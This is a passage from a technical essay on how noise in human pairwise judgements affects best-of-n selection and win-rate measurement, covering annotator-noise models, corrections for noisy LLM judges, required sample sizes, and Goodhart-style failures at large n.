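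This also explains why the graded models have a higher average error rate for the same agreement. Two people who both guess on a hard pair still agree half the time, so the disagreement rate understates how often they guess. In the extreme case, annotators guess on 40% of pairs and are always right on the rest. They disagree on 20% of pairs, and each is wrong on 20%. With 80% agreement, the average error rate is therefore between 11.3% and 20%, provided that annotators err independently and no pair misleads most of them.

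### Annotators who differ in skill or attention

In the model so far, all annotators are equally good. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to let them differ. In the first, an annotator pays attention to some share of the pairs and labels the rest at random. In the second, each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with a personal noise scale, so a careless annotator makes more mistakes on close pairs but still gets the obvious ones right.

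If people are always right when they pay attention, the attention model looks exactly like constant flips, and 80% agreement means that they guess on about 22.5% of pairs and get half of those wrong. Lapses and real difficulty in judging can also occur together. When Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018) tested *Hybrid-MST*, a method for choosing which pairs to compare, they simulated judges with normal noise on every score and then inverted 10% to 40% of the votes.

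Jang and colleagues' image data suggest a mixture of normal noise and occasional guessing. Normal noise small enough to give 84% accuracy on the hard pairs should have produced almost no errors on the easy ones, yet people got 3.3% of those wrong. Guessing on one pair in fifteen would produce about that error rate. People may also have sometimes judged by something other than the measured overlap.

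The overall agreement rate doesn't show how much annotators differ in skill. Suppose each annotator has a constant personal error rate, and we pick two at random from a large pool. Their agreement rate depends only on the pool's average error rate. They agree 80% of the time if everyone in the pool errs on 11.3% of pairs, but also if about 77% of the people never err and the other 23% choose at random. The difference matters to an editor choosing one colleague to do the ranking.

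Labels from three annotators on the same pairs are enough to estimate each annotator's error rate ε, if those rates are constant across pairs and the errors are independent. For any two annotators with agreement rate a, 2a − 1 equals the product of their individual values of 1 − 2ε. Suppose the editor agrees with Ann on 85% of pairs and with Ben on 75%, while Ann and Ben agree on 70%. The three products are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The square of the editor's value is 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 0.875, so her error rate is about 3%. Ann's is about 13% and Ben's about 23%.

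Larger projects estimate each annotator's skill and each item's score together. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of both graded models in which each annotator has a precision that multiplies the gap between scores. Annotators with very low precision choose nearly at random, so their votes have little effect on the estimated scores. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a multiplier that can also be negative, which represents an annotator who reliably prefers the worse output. Reversing that annotator's answers makes them as informative as a good annotator's.

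These methods need to know who gave each label, but not every dataset records this. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability in MultiPref, which records their identities, and in a version of HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, the researchers had to use each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity, which they acknowledge may make the estimates noisier.

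All of these methods also assume that annotators share one scale of quality and differ only in how accurately they judge it. If annotators want different things, pairwise choices may not reveal it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

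### Fresh and persistent noise

None of the formulas above specifies whether a ranker makes the same error when asked the same question again. The error may be new for each judgement (fresh noise), as when the editor misreads a sentence today but not tomorrow, or it may recur every time she is asked (persistent noise).

Computer scientists who study sorting with unreliable comparisons distinguish errors that can change when a question is repeated from errors that persist. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) assumes that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability and that repeated questions get new, independent answers. Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer then recovers the true order almost surely. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, allow only one answer per pair, as when one expert compares each pair of items. The whole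 order of a long list then cannot be recovered, because a single unreliable answer is the only direct evidence about which of two neighbours belongs first. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) prove in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that with persistent errors, some items may end up several places from where they belong, whatever the algorithm.

In both of those papers, each persistent error affects a single pair. A mistake about summaries A and B doesn't affect the comparison of A and C, so comparisons with other summaries still help to place A. A human ranker's persistent errors may well concern single outputs instead. If the editor overlooks a factual error in summary A, she will overrate A in every comparison. This corresponds to a Thurstone model with one noise draw per output, reused in every comparison.

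*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Graded noise would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few cases it could be chance. Choosing the scale's middle option the second time counted as a change of preference, so forced choices would probably have been more consistent.

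If all noise were fresh and people shared the same standards, a person would agree with themselves only as often as with someone else, and if all of it were persistent, they would never change their minds. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students fall between the two. Different students agreed about 72% of the time, and a student's ratings matched their own direct choices roughly 82% of the time. Under the Thurstone model, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.64 and 0.84, which imply that about 43% of the noise variance is fresh and 57% is persistent. The persistent share is probably higher, since the 82% likely underestimates how often students agree with themselves. That share also includes each student's stable tastes, which are not errors.

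Once a label is recorded, even fresh noise becomes persistent for anyone who uses the dataset. For one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model once and kept them fixed throughout training. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. By the limits given above, two annotators with that error rate would agree on only 55% to 66% of pairs, so this is a harsher test than most human data would provide.

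Some persistent errors never show up as disagreement because everyone makes them. Two annotators who both miss a false date will agree with each other, even if they repeat the comparison later, so a model fitted to their agreement rate would overestimate their accuracy. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists knowledge gaps and cognitive biases among the reasons annotators misjudge outputs, and proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences.

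### Telling the models apart

A single agreement rate cannot distinguish between these models, so choosing one requires other kinds of data. A rate of 80% could come from rankers who err equally often on all pairs, from rankers who err mostly on close pairs, or from a group in which a few rankers guess and the rest make no errors. It is also consistent with any mixture of fresh and persistent noise.

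Graded pairs, whose true gap is known from tests or expert measurement, show whether errors depend on the size of that gap. Several labels per pair can show this too, but three are not enough unless we know which annotator gave each one. Under every model here with independent errors, the pairwise agreement rate determines how often three anonymous annotators are unanimous. At 80% agreement, they are unanimous on 70% of pairs. With four labels and the same agreement rate, constant flips produce a two–two split on 6% of pairs, while either graded model produces one on about 11%, because the disagreements concentrate on the close pairs.

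Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that richer noise models can solve the problem. They accept that a model could include parameters for annotators and items, but argue that people with no opinion, people swayed by the wording and people with a firm opinion need different treatment rather than different amounts of noise. Their checks include repeating questions across sessions, rewording them and randomising the order of the options. These checks would miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the intended meaning was different, because that annotator's answers would be consistent.

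| Model | What it assumes | Fit to 80% agreement | Data that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flip | Every pair has the same chance of error | ε = 11.3% | Graded pairs, with the same error rate at every gap |
| Thurstone | Normal noise on each output's quality | σ = 0.49, ρ = 0.81 | Graded pairs, with errors vanishing quickly as the gap widens |
| Bradley–Terry–Luce | Gumbel noise on each output's quality | λ = 0.40 | Many graded pairs with wide gaps, or choices among three or more outputs |
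| Lapses of attention | Guessing on some pairs, no errors on the rest | Guessing on 22.5% of pairs | Very easy pairs mixed with repeats, with errors that come and go |
| Unequal skill | A personal error rate for each annotator | For example, 77% flawless and 23% guessing | Several labels per pair, with annotators' identities |
| Fresh noise | A new error with every judgement | Any of the values above | Repeated questions, with people contradicting themselves as often as they contradict others |
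| Persistent noise | The same error whenever the question recurs | Any of the values above | Repeated questions, with people standing by answers that others reject |

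## How much of the gain from a few samples does disagreement remove?

When annotators agree on 80% of pairs, a ranker's mistakes remove between 10% and 25% of the true gain over a fresh output, whether the ranker chooses from two samples or four. In an experiment, the apparent loss can reach 40% because the person who judges the result also makes mistakes.

### One person selects, another evaluates

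Suppose the editor asks for two summaries and keeps the one she prefers. A colleague, who doesn't know which one she kept, compares it with a random member of the same pair. Half the time the random one is the summary she kept, which counts as a tie, worth half a win. Otherwise it is the summary she rejected, and the colleague prefers the one she kept with probability a, the agreement rate.

measured win rate = ½ · ½ + ½ · a = 1/4 + a/2

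The measured win rate is 75% with perfect agreement, 65% with 80% agreement, and 50% if both annotators toss coins. The formula holds whatever the source of the disagreement, even if neither summary is truly better. The win rate is the agreement rate on another scale, so anyone with two labels for each pair can calculate it without running the experiment. If annotators agreed about one model's outputs as often as Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did about chatbot replies (72%), the measured win rate would be 61%.

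The gain over 50% is (2a − 1)/4, so disagreement multiplies the perfect ranker's 25-point gain by 2a − 1, which is 0.6 at 80% agreement. The true win rate is higher than the measured one. Replacing a with the chance that the editor's own choice is right gives a true win rate of 69.4% under constant flips and 67.8% under the Thurstone model.

### Two samples against a fresh output

When the opponent is a fresh output, how much of the gain disagreement removes depends on the noise model. The easier case is a constant flip probability ε, where the editor keeps the better of two summaries with probability 1 − ε and the worse one otherwise. The better summary beats a third, unseen one two times in three, and the worse summary beats it one time in three.

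true win rate = (1 − ε) · 2/3 + ε · 1/3 = 2/3 − ε/3

At 80% agreement ε is 11.3%, so the true win rate is 62.9%, compared with 66.7% for a perfect ranker. The colleague now compares her choice with the third summary. He reports a win if her summary is better and he judges correctly, or if it is worse and he judges wrongly. Writing w for the true win rate, we get

measured win rate = (1 − ε)w + ε(1 − w) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)²/6 = 1/2 + (2a − 1)/6

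which is 60% at 80% agreement. Noise enters twice, once when the editor selects and once when her colleague evaluates, and each time it multiplies the gain by 1 − 2ε, or 0.77. The perfect ranker's 16.7 points become 12.9 and then 10. Only the first reduction matters to someone who reads the summary. The second is a flaw in the measurement.

Both reductions are smaller under the Thurstone model. The gap the editor perceives between her two summaries has a correlation of √ρ/2 with the true gap between the first summary and the third. By Sheppard's theorem, the true win rate is then 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ/2)/π. The colleague's own noise lowers the correlation to ρ/2, so the measured win rate is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ/2)/π. At 80% agreement, the true win rate is 64.8% and the measured rate is 63.3%.

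| Agreement rate | Random member, measured | Fresh output, constant flips: true | Measured | Fresh output, Thurstone: true | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 58.3% | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| 72% | 61.0% | 61.1% | 57.3% | 63.1% | 60.3% |
| 63% | 56.5% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

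The Thurstone ranker does better here despite making more mistakes on average, because those mistakes fall mostly on close pairs, and the slightly worse of two similar summaries beats a third summary almost as often as the slightly better one does. Real annotators also err mostly on close pairs, so the Thurstone columns are probably more realistic.

The average gain in quality falls by about the same proportion. A perfect ranker gains 0.56 standard deviations from two samples, a Thurstone ranker with 80% agreement gains 0.51, and a constant-flip ranker gains 0.44.

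### Four samples

With four summaries, the result also depends on how the editor chooses her favourite. If she forms one impression of each and takes the strongest, as in the Thurstone model, her pick's true win rate against a fresh summary is 76.8% and its average gain is 0.93 standard deviations. If she compares them one after another, keeping the winner each time, and misjudges each comparison with probability 11.3%, the figures are 73.0% and 0.78. A perfect ranker would get 80% and 1.03.

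On the editor's hundred-point scale, where a single summary averages 60, that means the chosen summary averages about 69 or 68, compared with 70 for a perfect ranker. At this level of agreement, a noisy ranker choosing from four summaries does much better than a perfect ranker choosing from two.

### Correcting a measured win rate

If annotators flip each judgment with constant probability ε, the measured win rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)w, where w is the win rate without flips. It can't exceed 1 − ε, even if the selected output is better every time. Annotators who agree on 80% of pairs each err on 11.3% of them, which limits the measured win rate to 88.7%. If WebGPT's judges had erred at that rate, a perfect ranker of 64 answers would have scored 87.5%, compared with 98.5% under error-free judging. WebGPT scored 68%, so errors in judging could explain only part of its gap from 98.5%.

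If ε is known, we can solve for the true rate:

w = (measured win rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The correction raises a measured 60% to 62.9%, and would raise WebGPT's 68% to 73%. This correction is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the general version to language models that act as judges, allowing different error rates for outputs that are truly better and truly worse. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero.

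Dividing by 1 − 2ε makes the estimated gain less precise, because it enlarges the random error along with the gain and because the error rate itself has to be estimated from a limited number of labelled pairs. Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is more than the whole 16.7-point gain from a perfect best-of-2. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the intervals from this correction as largely uninformative in practice and gets narrower ones from other estimators. Leaving the judge's win rate uncorrected can be worse, since in one of that paper's tests the uncorrected interval never contained the true value.

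The correction also fails if the error rate was measured on the wrong pairs. Suppose the colleague is a Thurstone judge and reports 63.3%. Correcting that figure with the constant-flip rate of 11.3% gives 67.1%, which is higher than both the true 64.8% and the most any ranker could achieve. Because errors depend on how close the two outputs are, ε has to be measured on pairs like those in the evaluation, each with one selected output and one fresh one.

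*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates on one set of answers can be badly misleading when applied to another. Fiedler summarises a judge's error rates with J, which equals 1 − 2ε when both kinds of error are equally common. On biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Applying the error rates from one model's answers to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Something similar could happen in best-of-n if the selected outputs are longer or more polished than the rest and therefore harder to judge.

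Another problem arises when the "truth" used to measure a judge's errors is itself a human label. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the calibration measures how often the judge agrees with the annotator rather than how often it is right. A machine judge that errs on 5% of pairs would appear to err on 15% if we checked it against annotators who err on 11.3%.

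For best-of-2, the editor's true gain is (1 − 2ε)/6. If the annotators who check the judge err as often as the editor does, the correction divides by an extra factor of 1 − 2ε and gives a gain of 1/6. The editor's estimated win rate is then 66.7%, the same as a perfect ranker's, however noisy she is. A second correction would be possible if the human error rates were known and the judge and the annotators erred independently.

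### Using the same label twice

All of this assumes that the colleague makes a new judgement. If an experimenter instead takes the editor's own choice as the verdict on which summary is better, a becomes 1 and the measured win rate against a random member of the pair is 75%, even if the editor chose by tossing a coin.

Saunders and colleagues' figure of exactly 75% for best-of-2 by human choice uses the same label to choose the summary and to score it, so it doesn't measure how reliable their labellers were. Comparing the chosen summary with a new one doesn't fix this if the comparison uses the same person's ranking. Suppose one person ranks three summaries, and we take the higher-ranked of the first two and check whether it also ranks above the third. On average it does two times in three, even if the ranking is random.

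Asking the ranker to judge again is better than reusing the old label, but it still overstates the gain. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study matched their own earlier choices about 82% of the time, which would give a measured win rate of 66%, compared with 61% when a different student evaluates. The extra five points come from the ranker's stable tastes and repeated mistakes.

The same problem arises whenever people use the same data to choose a winner and report its score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and publish the best score, which tends to be too high. To correct this, they repeatedly split the test questions, choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other. For best-of-n with human rankers, the equivalent is to select with one annotator's labels and evaluate with another's.

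### An early experiment with best-of-2

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues used best-of-2 to test whether a language model can recognise and explain flaws in its own summaries. They compared three ways of producing a summary. The first took a single sample. The second drew two samples and kept the one the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The third also drew two, but had the model critique each and kept the one whose critique a person judged less serious. They used human rankings as the ground truth for all three.

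They preferred best-of-2 to measuring how accurately the model detects flaws, because a model can also raise that score by identifying which questions are hard. Best-of-2 tests only whether the model can tell apart two answers to the same question. It also puts all three methods on one scale.

Selecting by the model's own rating beat both taking a single sample and selecting by critique. The advantage over critiques showed no trend with model size, which suggested to Saunders and colleagues that even large models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out. They also tried larger n, with noisy results. With selection by rating, the gain from best-of-n seemed to grow slightly with model size. With selection by critique, best-of-4 consistently beat best-of-2, but best-of-8 may have been worse than best-of-4.

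The labellers agreed on about 75% of comparisons, so the practical ceiling was lower than 75%. If ties are ignored, even a perfect selector would have scored only 66% to 68% with an evaluator who agreed that often, and another labeller doing the selecting would have scored 62.5%. Independent errors shrink the differences between methods without changing their order.

Shared errors are more worrying, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. In their study, unaided labellers found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, while labellers shown model-written critiques found one in 78%. In summaries that a person had deliberately made misleading, unaided labellers found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. If the ranker and the evaluator both miss the same flaw, they agree, and the bad choice counts as a success in the measured win rate.

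The team first hoped to show that critiques make people's comparisons more accurate, using groups of five people as the ground truth. Critiques written by people helped measurably, but the small difference from model-written ones was within the noise. The team abandoned the approach because it needed so much labelling.

### How many comparisons an experiment needs

Noise makes a real gain expensive to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard approximation for the number of judgements needed to show that a win rate differs from 50%:

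number of judgements ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the measured win rate's distance from 50%, written as a fraction. With this many judgements, an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because δ is squared, an experiment needs 1/(2a − 1)² times as many judgements when the measured gain is multiplied by 2a − 1, which is 2.8 times as many at 80% agreement. Under constant flips, the ranker's errors and the evaluator's errors each multiply the number of judgements needed by 1.67.

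The table applies the formula to best-of-2 against a fresh output.

| Agreement rate | 1/(2a − 1)² | Judgements needed, constant flips | Judgements needed, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 263 | 150 |
| 75% | 4 | 379 | 199 |
| 72% | 5.2 | 489 | 247 |
| 63% | 14.8 | about 1,400 | 650 |

The multiplier of 2.8 is therefore the pessimistic case for fresh opponents. If errors fall mainly on close pairs, 80% agreement multiplies the number of judgements needed by only about 1.6. Correcting the win rate afterwards doesn't reduce that number, because the correction increases the uncertainty along with the gain.

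Comparing the selected summary with the rejected one can reduce the number of judgements needed. The measured win rate is then the agreement rate a, so δ is 0.3 at 80% agreement, and about 29 judgements are enough to show that the ranker does better than chance. For n = 2, the formula 1/4 + a/2 converts the result into a win rate against a random member of the pair, but converting it into a win rate against a fresh output still requires a noise model.

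Many published evaluations are too small for the differences they are meant to measure. Among 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 clear votes each, Lee found six with a win rate within ten points of 50%. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes. These are best-case figures, because Lee discards ties and assumes that judgements are independent. Lee concludes that an inconclusive comparison often reflects too few judgements and isn't evidence that the two models are equally good.

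Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate δ before deciding on a budget. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a need for about 731 judgements. This is only a rough guide, because the pilot's standard error is about seven points. A 56% result is also compatible with no difference, or with a difference large enough to detect with a few hundred judgements or fewer.

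Evaluations with machine judges have the same weakness. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 53 published comparisons of win rates and found that 70% of the claimed improvements were smaller than their benchmarks could reliably detect. The median claimed improvement was about seven points. Anand also found that a model won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If people have a similar bias, always showing the selected summary first would raise the measured best-of-2 gain from ten points to about fourteen, assuming constant flips and 80% agreement. Randomising the order removes this bias but does not reduce the number of judgements required.

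## Does the gain keep growing when n is large?

Whether the gain keeps growing depends on how often the ranker makes very large mistakes. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of pairs. If the noise in their impressions is normally distributed, the gain keeps growing with n and stays at about 90% of a perfect ranker's. If the noise follows the longer-tailed Gumbel distribution behind the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the gain cannot exceed about 2.5 standard deviations. If a few mistakes are enormous, the gain rises for a while and then falls back towards zero.

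Rare mistakes by the ranker matter more as n grows, because the winner tends to have a higher score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 outputs, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranker's scores about half the time. Mistakes that lift poor summaries into that top 1% have almost no effect on best-of-2, but they can decide a large share of best-of-64 choices.

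### Normal noise

In the Thurstone model, the editor's score for each summary is its true quality plus normal noise, and she keeps the summary with the highest score. When quality is also normally distributed, the average gain takes three steps to find:

1. Her scores vary more than true quality does, because the noise adds to the spread. Their standard deviation is √(1 + σ²), which equals 1/√ρ, so the highest of n scores averages m_n/√ρ.
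2. Part of any high score is luck. A summary with score s has an average quality of only ρ·s.
3. Multiplying the two gives the gain.

expected gain = √ρ · m_n

At 80% agreement, √ρ is 0.90. If the editor picks from 16 summaries, her favourite looks to her like 80 points on average but is worth about 76. With 100 summaries, it looks like 88 and is worth about 83.

The factor √ρ is the same at every n, so the gain has no ceiling, and each doubling of n adds 90% of what it would add with a perfect ranker. When n is large, making up the missing 10% takes many extra samples because each one adds little.

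| Agreement rate | √ρ | Gain from 16 samples | Equal to a perfect best-of- | Gain from 100 samples | Equal to a perfect best-of- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 1.59 | 11 | 2.26 | 51 |
| 75% | 0.84 | 1.49 | 9 | 2.11 | 35 |
| 72% | 0.80 | 1.41 | 8 | 2.00 | 27 |
| 63% | 0.63 | 1.11 | 4 to 5 | 1.58 | 11 |

At 80% agreement, noise has about the same effect as discarding a third of the samples when n is 16 and half when n is 100. A noisy ranker would need about 230 samples to match a perfect ranker's best-of-100. The true win rate falls less because it is already close to its maximum. With best-of-16, the chosen output beats a fresh one about 91% of the time, compared with 94% for a perfect ranker.

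### Choosing in a single look

Now suppose the editor looks over all n summaries at once and picks one according to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so that her chance of choosing a summary is proportional to exp(quality/λ), where λ measures how noisy her choices are. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) introduced the same rule as "soft best-of-n", a way to raise an output's reward without moving too far from what the base model would normally write. In that method, the developer chooses λ.

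Verdun and colleagues prove that as n grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches the base model's own distribution reweighted by exp(quality/λ):

limiting chance of an output = (base model's chance of writing it) · exp(quality/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the chances add up to 1. The reason is fairly simple. A very large batch contains good, mediocre and bad summaries in almost exactly the proportions in which the base model produces them. Doubling the batch doubles the number of excellent summaries, but it also doubles the number of mediocre ones competing with them, so the editor's chance of choosing an excellent one hardly changes.

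The theorem also gives the speed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is at most

log(1 + v²/n)

where v is the standard deviation of exp(quality/λ) across the base model's outputs, divided by its mean. For large n this is roughly v²/n, so doubling the number of samples halves the remaining distance. Verdun and colleagues show that no faster rate holds in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, they also prove that the average reward approaches its limit at a rate of 1/n.

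The convergence proofs assume a finite set of possible outputs, but Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) note in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that convergence holds whenever the normalizing constant Z is finite, as it is when quality is normally distributed. Reweighting a standard normal curve by exp(quality/λ) shifts it up by 1/λ without changing its width, so the average gain approaches a limit of 1/λ as n grows.

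| Agreement rate | λ | Largest possible gain, 1/λ | Equal to a perfect best-of- | Highest true win rate against a fresh output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 2.53 | 106 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 1.89 | 21 | 91% |
| 72% | 0.62 | 1.60 | 11 to 12 | 87% |
| 63% | 1.04 | 0.96 | 3 to 4 | 75% |

At 63% agreement, an editor who chooses this way from a million summaries gets a slightly worse summary on average than a perfect ranker choosing from four.

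With normal quality there is also an exact formula for any n, which follows from integration by parts:

expected gain = (1/λ) · P(two independent looks at the same n outputs pick different ones)

The gain equals 1/λ times the probability that two looks at the same summaries pick different winners, which an experimenter can observe. A probability can't exceed 1, so the gain can't exceed 1/λ. When agreement is 80%, 1/λ is 2.53 and two looks differ on 20% of pairs, so the gain with two summaries is 0.2 × 2.53, or 0.51. At the same level of agreement, two colleagues would pick different winners 36% of the time with four summaries and 79% of the time with a hundred.

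How soon the ceiling matters depends on the noise. With normal quality, v² equals exp(1/λ²) − 1, which is about 600 at 80% agreement but only about 1.5 at 63%. The noisier ranker is close to her ceiling after a few dozen samples. The better one is still some way below hers after a thousand, as these gains at 80% agreement show:

| n | Perfect ranker | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
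| 4 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.33 |
| Limit | none | none | 2.53 |

The two noisy rankers perform almost identically at n = 4 but very differently at n = 1,000, although both fit the same agreement rate. The difference comes from pairs in which one summary is much better than the other. Both rankers seldom misjudge these pairs, but the Bradley–Terry–Luce ranker does so more often. This rarely matters in a batch of four, but in a batch of a thousand the best summary has hundreds of much worse competitors, and the small chances of misjudging each pair add up.

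### Comparing one pair at a time

People rarely judge a hundred summaries at once. If the editor instead compares them one after another, keeping a current favourite, and each choice independently follows the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, she reaches the same limiting distribution and the same ceiling of 1/λ. Once her favourite follows that distribution, she replaces summary A with summary B exactly as often as B with A, so further comparisons don't improve her favourite on average.

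The ceiling is lower still if she misjudges every comparison with the same probability ε. However good her favourite is, each new summary then has at least that chance of displacing it. Solving for the long-run distribution of the favourite gives

P(favourite is below percentile u) = εu / (1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)u)

with u running from 0 to 1. At 80% agreement, where ε is 11.3%, the true win rate against a fresh output approaches 80.2% and the gain approaches 1.12 standard deviations. A perfect ranker does about as well with four or five samples. The editor has almost reached this limit after 16 summaries, with a win rate of 79.9%, and reading more is a waste of time.

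A knockout tournament avoids this. It also takes 15 comparisons to find a winner among 16 summaries, but no summary has to win more than four of them. With the same error rate, the winner beats a fresh output about 89% of the time, and the win rate approaches 100% as the tournament grows.

The formula √ρ · m_n assumes that the editor forms one impression of each summary and keeps it. If she instead keeps a favourite and judges it afresh against each new summary, the gain has a ceiling even with normal noise, because the favourite eventually loses to a much worse summary.

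### Why the tail of the noise decides

Gui and colleagues explain the difference between these models by noting that an extremely high score can mean either that the output is very good or that the error happened to be large and positive. As n grows, the winning score becomes more extreme, and whether the gain keeps growing depends on which explanation becomes more plausible.

With normal noise, each extra point of luck is rarer than the last by a growing factor, so a sufficiently extreme score is hard to explain by luck alone, and the winner is very likely to be good. With an exponential tail, which Gumbel noise has on its high side, that factor is constant. Beyond some level, a higher score is then no stronger evidence of quality than a slightly lower one, which produces the ceiling. With a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors are only a little rarer than large ones, so an extreme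 score is almost certainly a fluke.

Gui and colleagues prove that when noise is independent of quality and quality has an upper limit, the effect of increasing n depends on the tails of the noise. The winner's average quality approaches the best possible value with normal noise, levels off between that value and the base model's average with exponential tails, and returns to the base model's average with heavy tails. They also prove that more samples never lower the average quality if the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for normal and Gumbel noise. Neither of the standard models therefore predicts that reading more outputs will do harm when the editor forms one impression of each.

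Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result about heavy tails without requiring an upper limit on quality. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.) Their theorem concerns outputs whose score exceeds some cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of those outputs falls back to the average of the base model, provided that four conditions hold:

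- The error is independent of quality.
- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is extreme, the cause is almost always one huge error rather than two large ones.
- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. The chance that quality exceeds t, multiplied by some power of t greater than 1, must become negligible next to the chance that the error exceeds t.

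The result also holds for best-of-n, because choosing the highest of n scores is equivalent to choosing at random above a cut-off that varies and tends to rise with n. Under these conditions, an editor who compared an unlimited number of summaries would do no better than one who took the first. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors have very light tails, meaning that the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible next to the chance of one above t as t increases. Normal noise meets the tail condition, but Gumbel noise doesn't.

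Whether the noise is independent of quality matters as much as its tail. Gui and colleagues consider normal noise whose spread depends on the output's quality. At very large n, the winners come from whichever level of quality the ranker judges most erratically. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations where this kind of noise made large n harmful, the ranker still put 83% of pairs in the right order. A human ranker could easily have this problem, since a confident but false summary may look excellent to a reader who misses the error and terrible to one who spots it.

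### How a good ranker can fail at large n

Rare but serious misreadings can have the same effect as heavy-tailed errors, even when people score summaries from 0 to 100 and so can't make unboundedly large errors. Suppose an editor ranks summaries perfectly, except that she misreads one in a hundred, regardless of its quality, as superb. With probability 0.99ⁿ, she misreads none of the n summaries and picks the true best. Otherwise she picks a misread summary, whose quality is average in expectation. Her expected gain is therefore 0.99ⁿ · m_n.

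| n | Chance of no misreading | Expected gain | Thurstone ranker with 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 22 | 80% | 1.53 | 1.72 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.23 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.92 | 2.26 |

This editor's gain peaks at about 22 summaries, and with 100 she does worse than with four. Two editors like her who misread different summaries would agree on 98% of pairs, compared with 80% for the Thurstone judges, so they would score far higher on agreement, the usual measure of ranker quality. They do choose better than the Thurstone judges when there are four summaries, but worse when there are 16 or more.

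A trial with small n may not reveal ranking errors that are confined to the highest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if two rankers differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their results at n samples can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of quality. For δ = 1%, that limit is 4% of the range at n = 4 and 63% at n = 100.

Their simulations show how late a decline can begin. They drew quality from a uniform distribution and noise from Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. Each setting used 20,000 sets of candidates, with n up to 512. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the average quality rose and then fell. A higher correlation between score and quality delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the average was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it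 eventually returns to the base level. A t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is nearly identical to a normal distribution, so neither the shape of the noise nor a test with several hundred samples would have revealed the later decline.

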